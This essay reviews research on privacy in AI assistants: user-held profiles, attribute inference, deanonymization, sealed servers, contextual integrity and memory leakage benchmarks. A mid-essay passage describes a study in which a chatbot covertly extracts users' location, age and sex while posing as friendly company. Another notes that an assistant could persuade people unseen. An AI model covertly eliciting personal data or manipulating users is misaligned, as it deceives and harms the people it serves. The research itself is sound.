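A provider that kept no notes on its users could not lose them, sell them or guess anybody's religion from them. FIDIS's coffee machine worked on that principle, since the customer's own device held the profile and released only what the machine needed. The case for building assistants the same way is an argument from analogy:

1. Smart environments and assistants do the same job. They infer what people want in order to act on it.
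2. Smart environments could do that job with a user-held profile, which stays on the person's own device and releases only the preferences a service needs.
3. Whatever made this possible for smart environments also holds for assistants.
4. Therefore, assistants should work with user-held profiles.

Someone could accept the premises and still reject the conclusion, for example because a private assistant would cost too much. The premises also have problems, and the third has the most.

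### Thermostat settings and confidences

Sensors in the Colorado and Texas houses recorded temperature, movement and the use of a light switch, whereas people tell an assistant what they think, how they feel and what others have said to them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, measured how often people share personal information this way. They collected complete ChatGPT histories, totaling 1.24 million messages, from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and had a language model flag the messages that contained personal information.

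It flagged 34.5% of the messages. A quarter of the flagged messages were about work or education, and 11.6%, or about one in 25 of all messages, were about the user's mood, personality or state of mind. Smaller shares concerned family, illness and religion. On average, the first half of a history contained 52% of its flagged messages, so people kept disclosing things for as long as they used ChatGPT.

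Speech also conveys more kinds of information than device settings do. A shower dial set to 18 degrees is evidence of one person's preferred water temperature. The sentence "My manager thinks I'm lazy" expresses a belief, hints at a feeling and describes someone outside the conversation. People can also state preferences that their behaviour hides. For example, a man who watches television until two every morning can tell an assistant that he wishes he didn't.

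The best reply is that ambient intelligence was always meant to do more than adjust settings. FIDIS quotes ISTAG's promise of surroundings that respond to spoken wishes and can even "engage in intelligent dialogue". It also quotes a 2003 book that says they would respond to emotions too. The "Digital Me" in the European scenarios talked to Dimitrios's wife on the phone.

Behavioural records can also reveal as much as conversations do. Zaman and Garimella also obtained search and video histories for 212 of their Indian donors. They had the same language model guess six facts about each person from each kind of record. The scores are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall, as in the tests of Coco, and weights each group by its size.

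| What the model had to guess | Score from ChatGPT messages | Best score from search or video records |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 (Google searches) |
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 (YouTube searches) |
| Vote in the 2024 election | 0.52 | 0.46 (Google searches) |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 (Google searches) |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 (Google searches) |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 (YouTube searches) |

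With 212 people, a gap of a few points may be chance. The gender scores are also less impressive than they look, because 174 of the donors were men and guessing "man" every time would score 0.74. But YouTube searches did better than conversations on religion, so it would be wrong to object that speech reveals more about everything. Speech does add people's own account of their feelings, reasons and relationships.

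The reply therefore supports the claim that smart environments and assistants do the same job, but only if "smart environments" means the whole vision, including conversation. FIDIS worked out the user-held profile for coffee machines and restaurant listings. Nobody had shown that it would work for surroundings that people confide in. The analogy seems stronger than it is because "smart environments" means the whole vision in the first premise but only applications like the coffee machine in the second.

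### What FIDIS doubted

FIDIS was not sure of its design even for coffee machines and restaurants. As the story of Ronny showed, FIDIS left open whether a device that builds the profile on its own could be as intelligent as one that uses a central file, and it wanted a guarantee against copying that no device can enforce.

Building a profile takes a lot of computation. FIDIS expected networks of computers to share the work, but its own design gave all of it to a pocket device. The coffee machine, the shower and the restaurant database would also have to interpret the same profile. Existing standards for building automation were too specialised for this, and FIDIS thought the problem might already be holding back ambient intelligence.

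The design also made an exception that let a service store someone's data with that person's permission, which the device could give automatically in places its owner trusted. If a woman marked her office as trusted, her device could let the coffee company store her orders, and she might find years later that the company had a long record of them.

Some of these doubts no longer apply. Phone keyboards now learn well from their owners' typing on the device itself. Language models have largely removed the need for a common format because they can read ordinary sentences. Any assistant could understand a note such as "allergic to gluten", while a 2005 coffee machine would have needed a special field for it. In this respect, the user-held profile suits assistants better than it suited household devices. A file of plain notes would also let people switch assistants without starting again.

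So the second premise is reasonable for services with a few settings. The guarantee against copying did not yet exist in 2005, but sealed servers, described below, now nearly provide it.

### What the request gives away

A coffee machine needs four settings to make a cup of coffee, and it doesn't need to know why the customer wants it strong. But when Alice asks an assistant to write to her manager about sick leave, the assistant has to work from her reasons. A device that protects her profile can't withhold the fact that she has a fever, because that fact is part of her request.

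The device can still hold back everything else, though. When Alice asks for a restaurant the following week, it could send the note that she likes quiet places and leave out the one about her health. The provider would receive each request without a file connecting it to the others. This is a real improvement, since much of the worry about memory is about things said in one setting turning up in another.

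The gain depends on the device choosing the right notes. A shower always needs a temperature, but the preferences that matter to an assistant change with the request. The device could run a capable language model to pick the relevant notes, or it could send them all to avoid missing any, which would eliminate the gain.

### Users who rarely look alike

The coffee machine's customers could hide among others who ordered the same drink, because the menu was short. Free text has no such menu.

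If each yes-or-no fact about a person split the population in half and was unrelated to the others, every new fact would halve the number of people who fit. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 such facts would single out anyone on Earth. Real facts overlap and seldom divide people evenly, so more would be needed, but a long conversation about someone's job, town and family contains plenty.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on people. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts, then gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt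 cost between one and four dollars.

The researchers also tested the agent on 33 of the interviews that scientists had given to an AI interviewer run by Anthropic, which is closer to the case of an assistant. Anthropic had removed some details before publishing the transcripts. By the researchers' own judgement, the agent identified nine of the scientists.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their real names on a forum are probably easier to find than people who want to stay hidden. Scientists who describe their published research are probably easier still. On a harder task, matching Reddit users' accounts across different film communities, Lermen and colleagues' method found only 2.8% of the matches when they required 99% of its answers to be right. So a conversation doesn't always identify its author, but people's anonymity now depends on what they happen to say,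 and they can't count how many others would have said the same.

The older design may still suit short requests. Millions of people ask how many grams are in an ounce, so the question doesn't reveal who asked it. A device could send each such question as a separate conversation with no account attached, using an anonymous credential to prove that the user has paid. This would restore a large anonymity set for these questions. It would do little for a user who wants help with a divorce over three months, because to help her the assistant has to connect what she says today with what she said in March.

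### Inference without a stored profile

Even if a provider deletes every conversation as soon as it ends, a model can still draw conclusions about the user without a profile while the conversation lasts.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough test of this ability. In one example, a commenter mentions always getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer is from Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. The researchers collected comments from 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to infer up to eight facts about each user. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, ranging from 63% for income to 98% for sex. Using the models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers would have.

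The researchers worked out the correct answers themselves by reading the Reddit users' comments, and counted only those they were fairly sure of. The 85.5% therefore means that GPT-4 usually agreed with careful human readers on facts those readers could find, not that it could discover 85% of what there was to know about a stranger.

An editing program on the user's device is only a partial solution. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, names, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy, down from 86%. The edited text still contained slang and references to local habits. A stronger editor could remove these as well, but an assistant often needs such details to give a good answer.

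An assistant can also ask questions to get more information, which a coffee machine that receives four settings cannot do. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues told a chatbot to be good company while secretly finding out its user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were told not to reveal any of this. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot got 59% of the facts right.

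Later studies used what people reported about themselves. Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3 to identify messages in which the user had directly stated an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and removed them. They then asked the same model to infer three facts from what remained of 1,057 histories.

| Fact | Always guessing the largest group | A simpler statistical program | Llama 3.3 |
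|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Country was the easiest trait to infer, partly because people who write in Portuguese are probably in Brazil. For age, the language model did hardly better than the simpler program. Its explanations relied on stereotypes, such as that technical questions suggest a man, good English suggests an American, and modern interests suggest someone young. It recognised only half of the women and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. These errors did not make the people it misjudged any safer, because an assistant might treat a Nigerian engineer as an American.

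Half of the correct guesses about country and gender had settled by the time the model had read 5% of a donor's history, the smallest share tested. But the donors had written roughly a thousand messages each on average, so 5% came to about fifty messages.

Single conversations reveal much less. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, gave a recent model, Kimi K2.6, about 7,500 real conversations and asked it to describe each user. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven traits, gender and proficiency in English. On education it scored 33 out of 100, while always guessing the most common group would have scored 60. The model might have done better with its reasoning mode on, which the researchers had switched off to save money. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*,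 compared three models' guesses about personality from 555 interviews with questionnaires the interviewees had filled in, and concluded that the models' ability was limited.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked three models for advice at the end of such conversations. Recommended salaries differed by at most $571 between demographic groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of conversation, such as travel or looking for a job, predicted the advice better than the user's demographic group. So a conversation can change how a model treats someone even if the model has inferred nothing about them. In that case, checking for wrong inferences would not reveal the change.

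A defender of the analogy could fairly object that ambient intelligence also involved judging strangers. The shower's first setting came from a group profile, and no device could have prevented that. An inference that leaves no record also can't be reused later. Both points are right, and they show that inference without a stored profile is not unique to assistants. Assistants differ in how much information they have to work with. FIDIS could limit a machine's conclusions by limiting its information to four settings, but an assistant that received so little would be useless for most of what people ask of it. Research has been slow to address this difference. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on language models and privacy, only 5.8% of the published work deals with inferring people's attributes indirectly.

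### User traits inside the model

In most of these experiments, researchers asked a model to guess. Researchers have also tried to find out whether a model infers what its user is like without being asked, by looking at its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes for this. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from the activations. Theirs calculated

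p = σ(θ · x)

where x is a list of 5,120 activations, θ is a list of weights that the probe learns, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the user belongs to a certain group. They trained probes on a model called Llama 2, with conversations in which AI systems had played users of a given age, gender, education or social class. The probes then recognised these traits in new conversations 94–98% of the time.

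The researchers also pushed the activations towards one group or another by adding a multiple of a second list of numbers, v:

new activations = x + N × v

This changed the model's answers. It had suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked how to get to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's class to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

The accuracy of the probes is weak evidence for this striking result. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how well one could predict the same traits without a language model, by counting words and short strings of letters in the same conversations.

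| Trait | Counting words and letters | Probe on the model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 97% | 96% |
| Social class | 96% | 97% |

Garg calls the simple method's score the floor and the best possible score the ceiling, and proposes judging a probe by how much of the gap it closes:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender this is (94 − 92) / (100 − 92), or a quarter, but a difference of only two points could be chance. The role-played users' wording revealed who they were, so the probes would have scored well whether or not the model had formed a picture of them. As Garg notes, this doesn't show that the model had no such picture.

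This criticism doesn't apply to the Hawaii experiment, which didn't depend on the probes' scores. The experiment shows that a model can treat people differently by class when something shifts its activations toward a particular class. But the researchers caused that shift, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had already assumed a class for an ordinary user.

Real conversations provide only weak evidence that models form a picture of users without being told about them. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on two models and found that the probes generally did better than chance, but usually with F1 scores below 0.3. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports, however, that when users introduced themselves at the start of a conversation, models largely retained the information. At the end, the user's stated social class still ranked as most likely at least 99% of the time,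 although for gender the figure fell to 69% in one model. The probed models were all fairly small, so a leading assistant might form a better picture.

Such a picture would be hard to control with the older tools, because users couldn't find it in the notes or remove it by deleting them. But it disappears when the conversation ends, and the provider could let people see and change it. Chen and colleagues built a display that did this and tested it with 19 people, who liked seeing how the chatbot had classified them. The estimates on such a display are only as accurate as the probe that produces them, so Garg's criticism applies there too.

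### Models on the user's own device

The biggest difference from the coffee machine is that an ordinary assistant's provider has to handle the user's messages in readable form. FIDIS wanted to keep the profile away from the companies that run services, but an ordinary assistant is a model on the provider's servers, and it can't answer a message without processing the text. Encrypting the message in transit doesn't help, because the server has to decrypt it first.

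If the model runs on the user's own phone or computer, the text never leaves the device, so nobody else can store it, link it to earlier messages or recognise its author. This is better protection than FIDIS offered, because its coffee machine still received an order.

Apple has partly done this. In June 2026 it described two language models that run on its devices, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. At four bits per parameter, the larger model would take up 10 gigabytes, about all the working memory of a good phone. It therefore stays in the phone's storage, and for each request the software loads only the parts likely to be useful, between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time. This works only on Apple's most capable hardware.

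Apple sends its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and operating other software, to a larger model on a server. An assistant that operates other software is likely to need the user's email, calendar and contacts, so the requests that leave the phone may contain some of the most personal material. It is hard to tell how much worse the local models are, because Apple did not publish a comparison with its server models. It did compare the new 3-billion-parameter local model with its predecessor, and graders preferred the new model on 46% of prompts and the old one on 23%.

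A local model also doesn't solve some problems. It can stereotype the phone's owner as readily as a remote model can. The phone still holds information about the owner's friends, who never agreed to that, and a thief who unlocks it gets everything stored there. People with cheap phones get less of the protection, or none.

### Servers that the provider cannot read

The other reply keeps the large model on a server but prevents the provider from reading users' requests. Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Before the phone sends a request, it checks a cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. If Apple has approved that software, the phone encrypts the request so that only a server running that software can read it. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and discards the text.

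Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards |
| Enforceable guarantees | The technology itself imposes the limits, so they don't depend on staff following a policy |
| No privileged runtime access | Engineers have no special way into a running server, even to repair a fault |
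| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot go after one person's requests without attacking the system as a whole |
| Verifiable transparency | Outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published |

At first, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. In January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced that Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini. In June, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to computers in Google's data centres with NVIDIA and Intel processors. According to The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026), the new version of Siri sends each request to the device, Apple's servers or a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. If that figure is right, the Gemini model is 60 times the size of the largest one on the phone, and it can process a user's messages without either company being able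 to read them. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a sealed system for its own assistant features, and Meta has built one for AI features in WhatsApp.

Sealed servers come much closer than a promise does to the guarantee against copying that FIDIS wanted. Because a sealed server keeps no data from a request after answering it, an assistant's memory has to be stored elsewhere. Tiny Core Studios (2026), a small software company's blog, reports that Siri's conversation history stays on the device and in online storage that only the user can decrypt. Sealed servers and this kind of storage together come close to the user-held profile, because the user holds the notes, her device can send the relevant ones with each request, and the server does not keep them.

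Users still have to trust Apple, which decides which software its devices will accept and could approve a version that leaks data. Because Apple publishes the software, researchers could notice a leak, but ordinary users can't check for themselves and depend on researchers to look. The hardware could also contain a flaw. To reduce that risk, Apple keeps a public-style ledger of the Google machines, where it can add entries but not change them, and requires proofs for the most sensitive components that rely on at least two independent manufacturers. When Apple announced the Google version, some of the protections were not yet in place, and it planned to phase those in over the summer.

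Sealing a server also does not change how the model handles a request. The model still reads the whole request, may draw conclusions from it and adapts its answer accordingly. An assistant that uses what it has read to persuade someone can do so just as well where nobody is watching, and perhaps with less risk of discovery.

Few providers have chosen this arrangement for their main assistants, perhaps for commercial reasons. Apple does not train its models on users' private data or conversations, but a company that uses conversations to improve its product, or plans to sell advertising alongside them, would lose some of their value if it could not read them. Meta has said that it plans encryption of this kind for Muse, but OpenAI and Anthropic still hold ChatGPT's and Claude's notes.

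### Choices that reveal the profile

Even if all of this works and no company can read the notes or the conversation, an assistant that acts for its user still has to deal with others, such as restaurants, colleagues and shops, who can see what it chooses.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied what such outsiders could learn. An agent that books only vegetarian restaurants reveals something about its user's diet, even if it would refuse to answer questions about that diet. The researchers recovered information from hidden profiles by making ordinary requests and comparing the agent's choices. Their method scored more than six times as high as the best earlier method on their combined measure. It also worked on three commercial memory services and a working personal agent. Much of the information still leaked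 when defences checked each response separately. Stricter controls that tracked the whole exchange reduced the leak but made the agent less useful.

The trade-off is hard to avoid, because a profile that never affected the agent's choices would reveal nothing but would also be useless. The coffee machine also learned its customers' tastes from their orders, but only in coffee. An agent's profile covers most of a person's life, and many outsiders can observe the agent's choices.

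FIDIS's idea of showing each service a different part of the profile is still useful here if adapted. An agent could use only the notes about food when dealing with a restaurant, and only the notes about working hours with a colleague. The restaurant could then still discover the user's diet, but not their job search.

### Which features carry over

Most assistants, as companies now run them, do not meet the conditions that made the user-held profile possible, because the provider can read everything. Assistants that run on the user's device or on sealed servers meet those conditions for storage but not for inference.

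| Feature of the older design | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's device keeps the profile | Yes | Notes are short enough for any phone to hold |
| The same profile works with every service | Yes, more easily than before | Models read plain sentences, so services need no common format |
| The device releases only what the task needs | Partly | It can withhold old notes, but not the content of the request |
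| The service does not receive a name | Partly | A credential can replace an account, but the text may identify its author |
| The service keeps no copy | Partly | On-device models and sealed servers can ensure this, but ordinary servers only promise it |
| Outsiders see only the preferences released to them | Partly | An agent's choices can reveal other notes it draws on |
| Many users look the same | No, except for short and common questions | Free text has no fixed menu of values |
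| The service can infer little from what it receives | No | A model can draw conclusions from ordinary text |
| Withholding the profile prevents personal treatment | No | The model adapts its answers to the conversation itself |

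## When an inference is intrusive

An assistant that inferred nothing about its users would be of little use. Someone who mentions a toddler when asking for a dinner recipe expects a dish without much salt or chilli, even if they don't say so. This section is about which inferences people have reason to object to.

### Sensitivity, control and setting

On one common view, whether an inference is intrusive depends only on its subject matter. It is intrusive if it concerns something people usually keep private, such as their health, religion or debts. The EU's rules on special-category data reflect the same idea.

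Another answer is that privacy means control over information about oneself. On this view, an inference is intrusive if the person it describes can't see, correct or prevent it, or decide who receives it. FIDIS put the profile on a device that its owner carries to give the owner this control.

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different account, contextual integrity, in which people have privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting where they gave it. A patient who shows a doctor a rash expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. The difference is the recipient, since the rash is equally sensitive in both cases and the patient may have no direct control over what the doctor tells anyone.

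The theory describes each flow of information with five parameters. The table applies them to an assistant that has correctly guessed from a woman's questions that she is pregnant.

| Parameter | The assistant adapts a recipe | The provider tells a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (whom the information is about) | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman, whose questions contain the clues | The provider |
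| Recipient | The assistant | The shop |
| Information type | Pregnancy | Pregnancy |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it passes) | To help her cook | To sell her things |

Inferences fit this scheme a little awkwardly, because the woman never told the assistant that she was pregnant. The assistant inferred it from her questions about nausea and cheese. One approach is to treat the conclusion as new information and ask whether people in that setting would expect the recipient to have it.

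### Four hard cases

Suppose the woman asks for a pasta recipe, and the assistant leaves out the wine and raw-milk cheese because it guesses she is pregnant. Pregnancy is health information, so the guess is intrusive by the sensitivity test, although many people in her position would be glad of it. A supporter of the test could say that the guess is intrusive but worth making. In that case, deciding what the assistant may do requires a criterion other than sensitivity.

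By the control test, the inference is intrusive if she can't find the guess and delete it. If the assistant simply leaves wine out of the recipe, she may never learn that it guessed she was pregnant. That could hurt her later, for example if she has a miscarriage and the assistant keeps planning meals for a pregnancy.

Under contextual integrity, the nearest comparison is a friend cooking for her. A friend who guesses that she is pregnant will often leave out the wine and say nothing until she announces it. An assistant that does the same follows the norm, whereas congratulating her would break it. But the friend's silence is acceptable partly because the friend isn't keeping a file. If a company stays silent, she can't correct a record she doesn't know exists. Contextual integrity and control therefore conflict on whether the assistant should tell her what it has inferred.

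The tests mostly give the same result if the provider passes the guess to a shop that sells prams. The recipient and the terms have both changed, and she has lost control of the information. The sensitivity test is the weakest here because the information is the same as before, so it can't explain why telling the shop is so much worse than changing the recipe. The control test also has a gap, because if she accepted long terms of service when she opened her account, she formally agreed to the sale. Contextual integrity can treat consent as one of the terms of a flow, but a box she ticked two years before the pregnancy is poor evidence that she accepts this flow.

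The ranking reverses when a guess is wrong but harmless. One ChatGPT user in the study by Monteiro and colleagues had brainstormed ideas for a class called "acting for business", and the software concluded that the user was interested in acting. That conclusion isn't sensitive, and as long as it stays in the assistant's notes, it doesn't flow anywhere it shouldn't. Its being wrong matters less here, because contextual integrity concerns where information goes more than whether it is true. Only the control test provides a clear objection, which is that people should be able to correct what a system has concluded about them.

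In the last case, the inference is about someone who has never used the assistant. A man asks how to support a friend who has stopped drinking and goes to a weekly Tuesday meeting he won't discuss. The assistant correctly concludes that the friend is recovering from alcoholism. The sensitivity test rightly applies to the friend even though he didn't write the message, but it would also count against asking a sister or a doctor for the same advice.

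The friend has no control, and the user's settings don't help him. Taken strictly, the control test would make every inference about a non-user intrusive, even that he would like an alcohol-free beer at dinner. Giving him control would also mean telling him what the user had asked. Contextual integrity gives a more plausible answer. People ask for advice about their friends, expecting the conversation to stay private, so the assistant may use its conclusion to answer the question. Storing that conclusion on a page about the friend, as Muse does with its users' contacts, and bringing it up months later is much harder to defend.

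Contextual integrity handles most of these cases best, but it depends on existing norms. People have had only a few years to think about what assistants may infer, compared with centuries to work out what a doctor may repeat. It is also unclear which norms apply, because an assistant resembles both a sister and a company's records department, and a sister may draw conclusions that would be strange coming from the records department. Companies can also change what people expect. If every shop learned about its customers' pregnancies, people would come to expect it, and an account based only on expectations would give no grounds for objecting. A defender of the theory can reply that norms can be criticized too. Medical confidentiality, for example, is a good norm because patients who couldn't rely on it would tell their doctors less.

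### What people said and what they disclosed

Researchers studied people's expectations of personalised services long before assistants existed. Van de Garde-Perik, de Ruyter and Markopoulos (2004) ran an experiment with an online music recommender that used information about people's musical tastes and personality traits. Participants could choose how much of each to disclose. They considered their personality traits more personal than their musical tastes, but disclosed about as much of both.

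Participants did not hold back more about their personalities, which suggests that sensitivity alone does not decide what people share. The setting may have reassured them. In her thesis, *Ambient intelligence & personalization* (2009), van de Garde-Perik reports that participants felt protected because the recommender was part of a research project, even though she had tried to offer a real service. She concludes that disclosure also depends on the recipient, the expected use and the level of anonymity, which are close to Nissenbaum's parameters. Because the research setting made participants feel protected, the experiment is a poor guide to what people would disclose to a company.

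The thesis also tested what kinds of control people want. Participants had trouble understanding privacy guidelines, and they understood written scenarios better than videos. When they chose between pairs of guidelines for a health-care service, they most valued access to their own data, followed by information about who else had access to it.

Van de Garde-Perik then asked people to compare three interfaces for setting their privacy preferences. One had separate settings for the recipient, the purpose and the type of information, which is close to how contextual integrity describes information flows. Another let people block certain uses of certain information. The third was based on how people present themselves to others by choosing what to reveal. Participants rated it best overall, although their opinions varied widely. So even if contextual integrity is a good account of when an information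 flow is wrong, it may not be a good basis for a settings interface. Perceived usefulness had the largest effect on whether people intended to use an interface, while perceived risk had no significant effect.

### Reactions to inferences from people's own chats

In Monteiro and colleagues' study, 18 participants reacted to actual inferences about themselves. Each participant chose one inference from each of six categories, such as interests, relationships and goals. From the remaining inferences in each category, the software added the one it scored as most sensitive. One inference was missing from the data, so participants rated 215 in total, using five-point scales.

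Participants rated their comfort at 4.0 on average. On a separate questionnaire about their feelings, they averaged 4.3 for "interested" and 1.7 for "upset". One compared the experience to reading a journal. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprising. The 12 unsurprising ones had an average comfort rating of 3.17, compared with 1.74 for the 23 surprising ones. "Oh, my God, it knows," said a woman whom the software had described as possibly isolated. She didn't dispute the conclusion, but she hadn't expected anyone to be able to reach it from her chats. The sensitivity test doesn't easily explain this difference, because an unsurprising inference can be just as sensitive. Contextual integrity can explain it if people expect an assistant to receive their questions but not everything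 that can be inferred from them.

Some of the discomfort came from errors. In 22 cases, people found an inference both inaccurate and uncomfortable. When one participant pasted in a job advertisement, the software treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. It treated another participant's single request as a lasting habit. In another 15 cases, the inference was accurate, but people didn't want it revealed. These included one about gender identity and one about unpublished research.

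People also considered 23 of the 166 accurate inferences not worth the system knowing. In the interviews, 12 participants said they objected because the inference came from outside their main use of ChatGPT. One who used it for work didn't think it needed to remember anything about family. Nine couldn't see why the system needed the information, and only five mentioned that the subject was sensitive. These answers favour contextual integrity, but Monteiro and colleagues may have been readier to find it because they had also used that theory to design their software's sensitivity scores and interpret their results.

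Their clearest result concerns who receives an inference.

| Recipient and use | Comfort, all inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

The drop from the first row to the second corresponds to the difference between the recipe and the pram shop. The questions changed both the recipient and the use at once, so the drop can't show which people object to more. The bottom row is also less certain, since about half the participants found the idea of such tools too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

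Inferences about relationships had the lowest ratings for every recipient, which suggests that people feel some responsibility for information about others. But the ratings came only from the people who did the typing. The study didn't include anyone in the position of the friend who goes to a meeting on Tuesdays.

Eighteen people are enough to reveal kinds of discomfort that researchers hadn't thought of, but too few to show how common each kind is. Even in a random sample, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with a true share between about 52% and 94%. This sample wasn't random, since all the participants were in the United States, most used language models daily and they were very familiar with AI. The share of inferences that made them uncomfortable doesn't generalize either, because participants and software deliberately picked inferences that stood out or seemed sensitive.

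### Inferences that people can't see

Curiosity was less prominent when researchers asked people about AI memory without showing them what a system had inferred about them. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students in their early twenties, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example.

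Many of them misunderstood how memory works. Some thought it ended with the conversation, which could lead them to disclose more. Others thought the company was training the model on their chats, and that it might one day reveal their secrets to strangers. Some correctly thought that software picks out and stores certain points, and many said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

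They did see advantages in memory. It would save them from repeating themselves, and for some the sense of being known outweighed their worries about privacy. They protected themselves by leaving out bank details, removing names or refusing to use memory at all. These precautions work for facts that people decide to type, but they didn't protect participants from what a model might infer from the rest. One compared being subject to such inferences to "running naked". Participants wanted to see what the system had inferred, how confident it was and which memories it had used in an answer. They also wanted to delete inferences, though one doubted that pressing "delete" would remove anything from the company's database.

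The two groups differed in nationality, age and experience, so the contrast with the American study may have several causes. Nationality is probably not the main one, because Zhang and colleagues expect people in Western countries to be more cautious about memory, not less. Another likely cause is that the American participants saw their inferences on a screen, where they could check the messages behind each one and skip any they found too sensitive. The software also wasn't going to use the inferences in their next conversation. Seeing a profile can itself be reassuring, and Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which a privacy dashboard reduced people's concern.

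In ordinary use, people don't see the inferences made about them. An assistant may conclude that someone is anxious and start giving shorter, gentler answers, but that person can't react to a conclusion they never see. One of Monteiro's participants thought this kind of hidden adjustment would be creepier than a visible recommendation. The high comfort ratings are good evidence that people would welcome a chance to inspect inferences about themselves, but much weaker evidence that they accept inferences they can't inspect.

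### Messages that contain too much

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants can follow people's norms by giving models a memory full of personal facts and asking them to write messages to particular recipients, such as a landlord, a bank or a doctor.

The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each, covering subjects such as money, health, legal trouble and relationships. Each person had about 46 tasks. A fact could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. For example, high blood pressure belonged in a message to the doctor but not in one to a financial adviser. GPT-5 labelled which facts to share or withhold for each task, playing people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels that were the same across all these roles, leaving about 7 facts to share and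 84 to withhold in a typical task.

Each model wrote every message five times. A fact counted as leaked if it appeared even once where it didn't belong. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that a message included.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
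| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

These high figures come partly from counting the worst of many attempts. If a fact has a probability p of appearing in one message, its probability of appearing at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 5% chance of a leak per message becomes a 23% chance of at least one leak after five messages. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts after a single task, but 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25% when it wrote each message five times. The cumulative figure matters more for somebody who uses an assistant every day, because a disclosure can't be undone once a landlord, for example, has read the message.

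The models often identified the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave a university's financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also leaked 14% of those it didn't need. In other examples, a model told a landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended, and told an emergency department about a withheld bonus. When asked to be more careful, GPT-5 leaked less but also left out necessary facts. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful encourages them to share whatever they have. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) supports this with evidence that further training for helpfulness can make a model worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones.

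The norms in this test came from GPT-5 rather than from landlords and tenants, although keeping only unanimous labels reduces this problem. All eight models tested are from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have improved a lot at leaving out facts they shouldn't state, but much less at avoiding hints at them.

### Replies that give clues

CIMemories counted a leak only if the message stated the whole fact explicitly. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) asked what a recipient could work out from a message that didn't state it. In one example, an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes through a travel coordinator at work. It asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The coordinator can easily guess that the user has diabetes, even though the word never appears.

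The researchers built 950 test cases from ten invented people, ten sensitive attributes and ten everyday tasks, leaving out implausible combinations such as a pregnant man. The attributes included pregnancy, high blood pressure, Judaism, Islam and low income. Most tasks involved arranging meals, travel or lodging. Each person's memory held 27 ordinary notes and three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute. They measured leaks only where the task didn't require the model to act on those three records.

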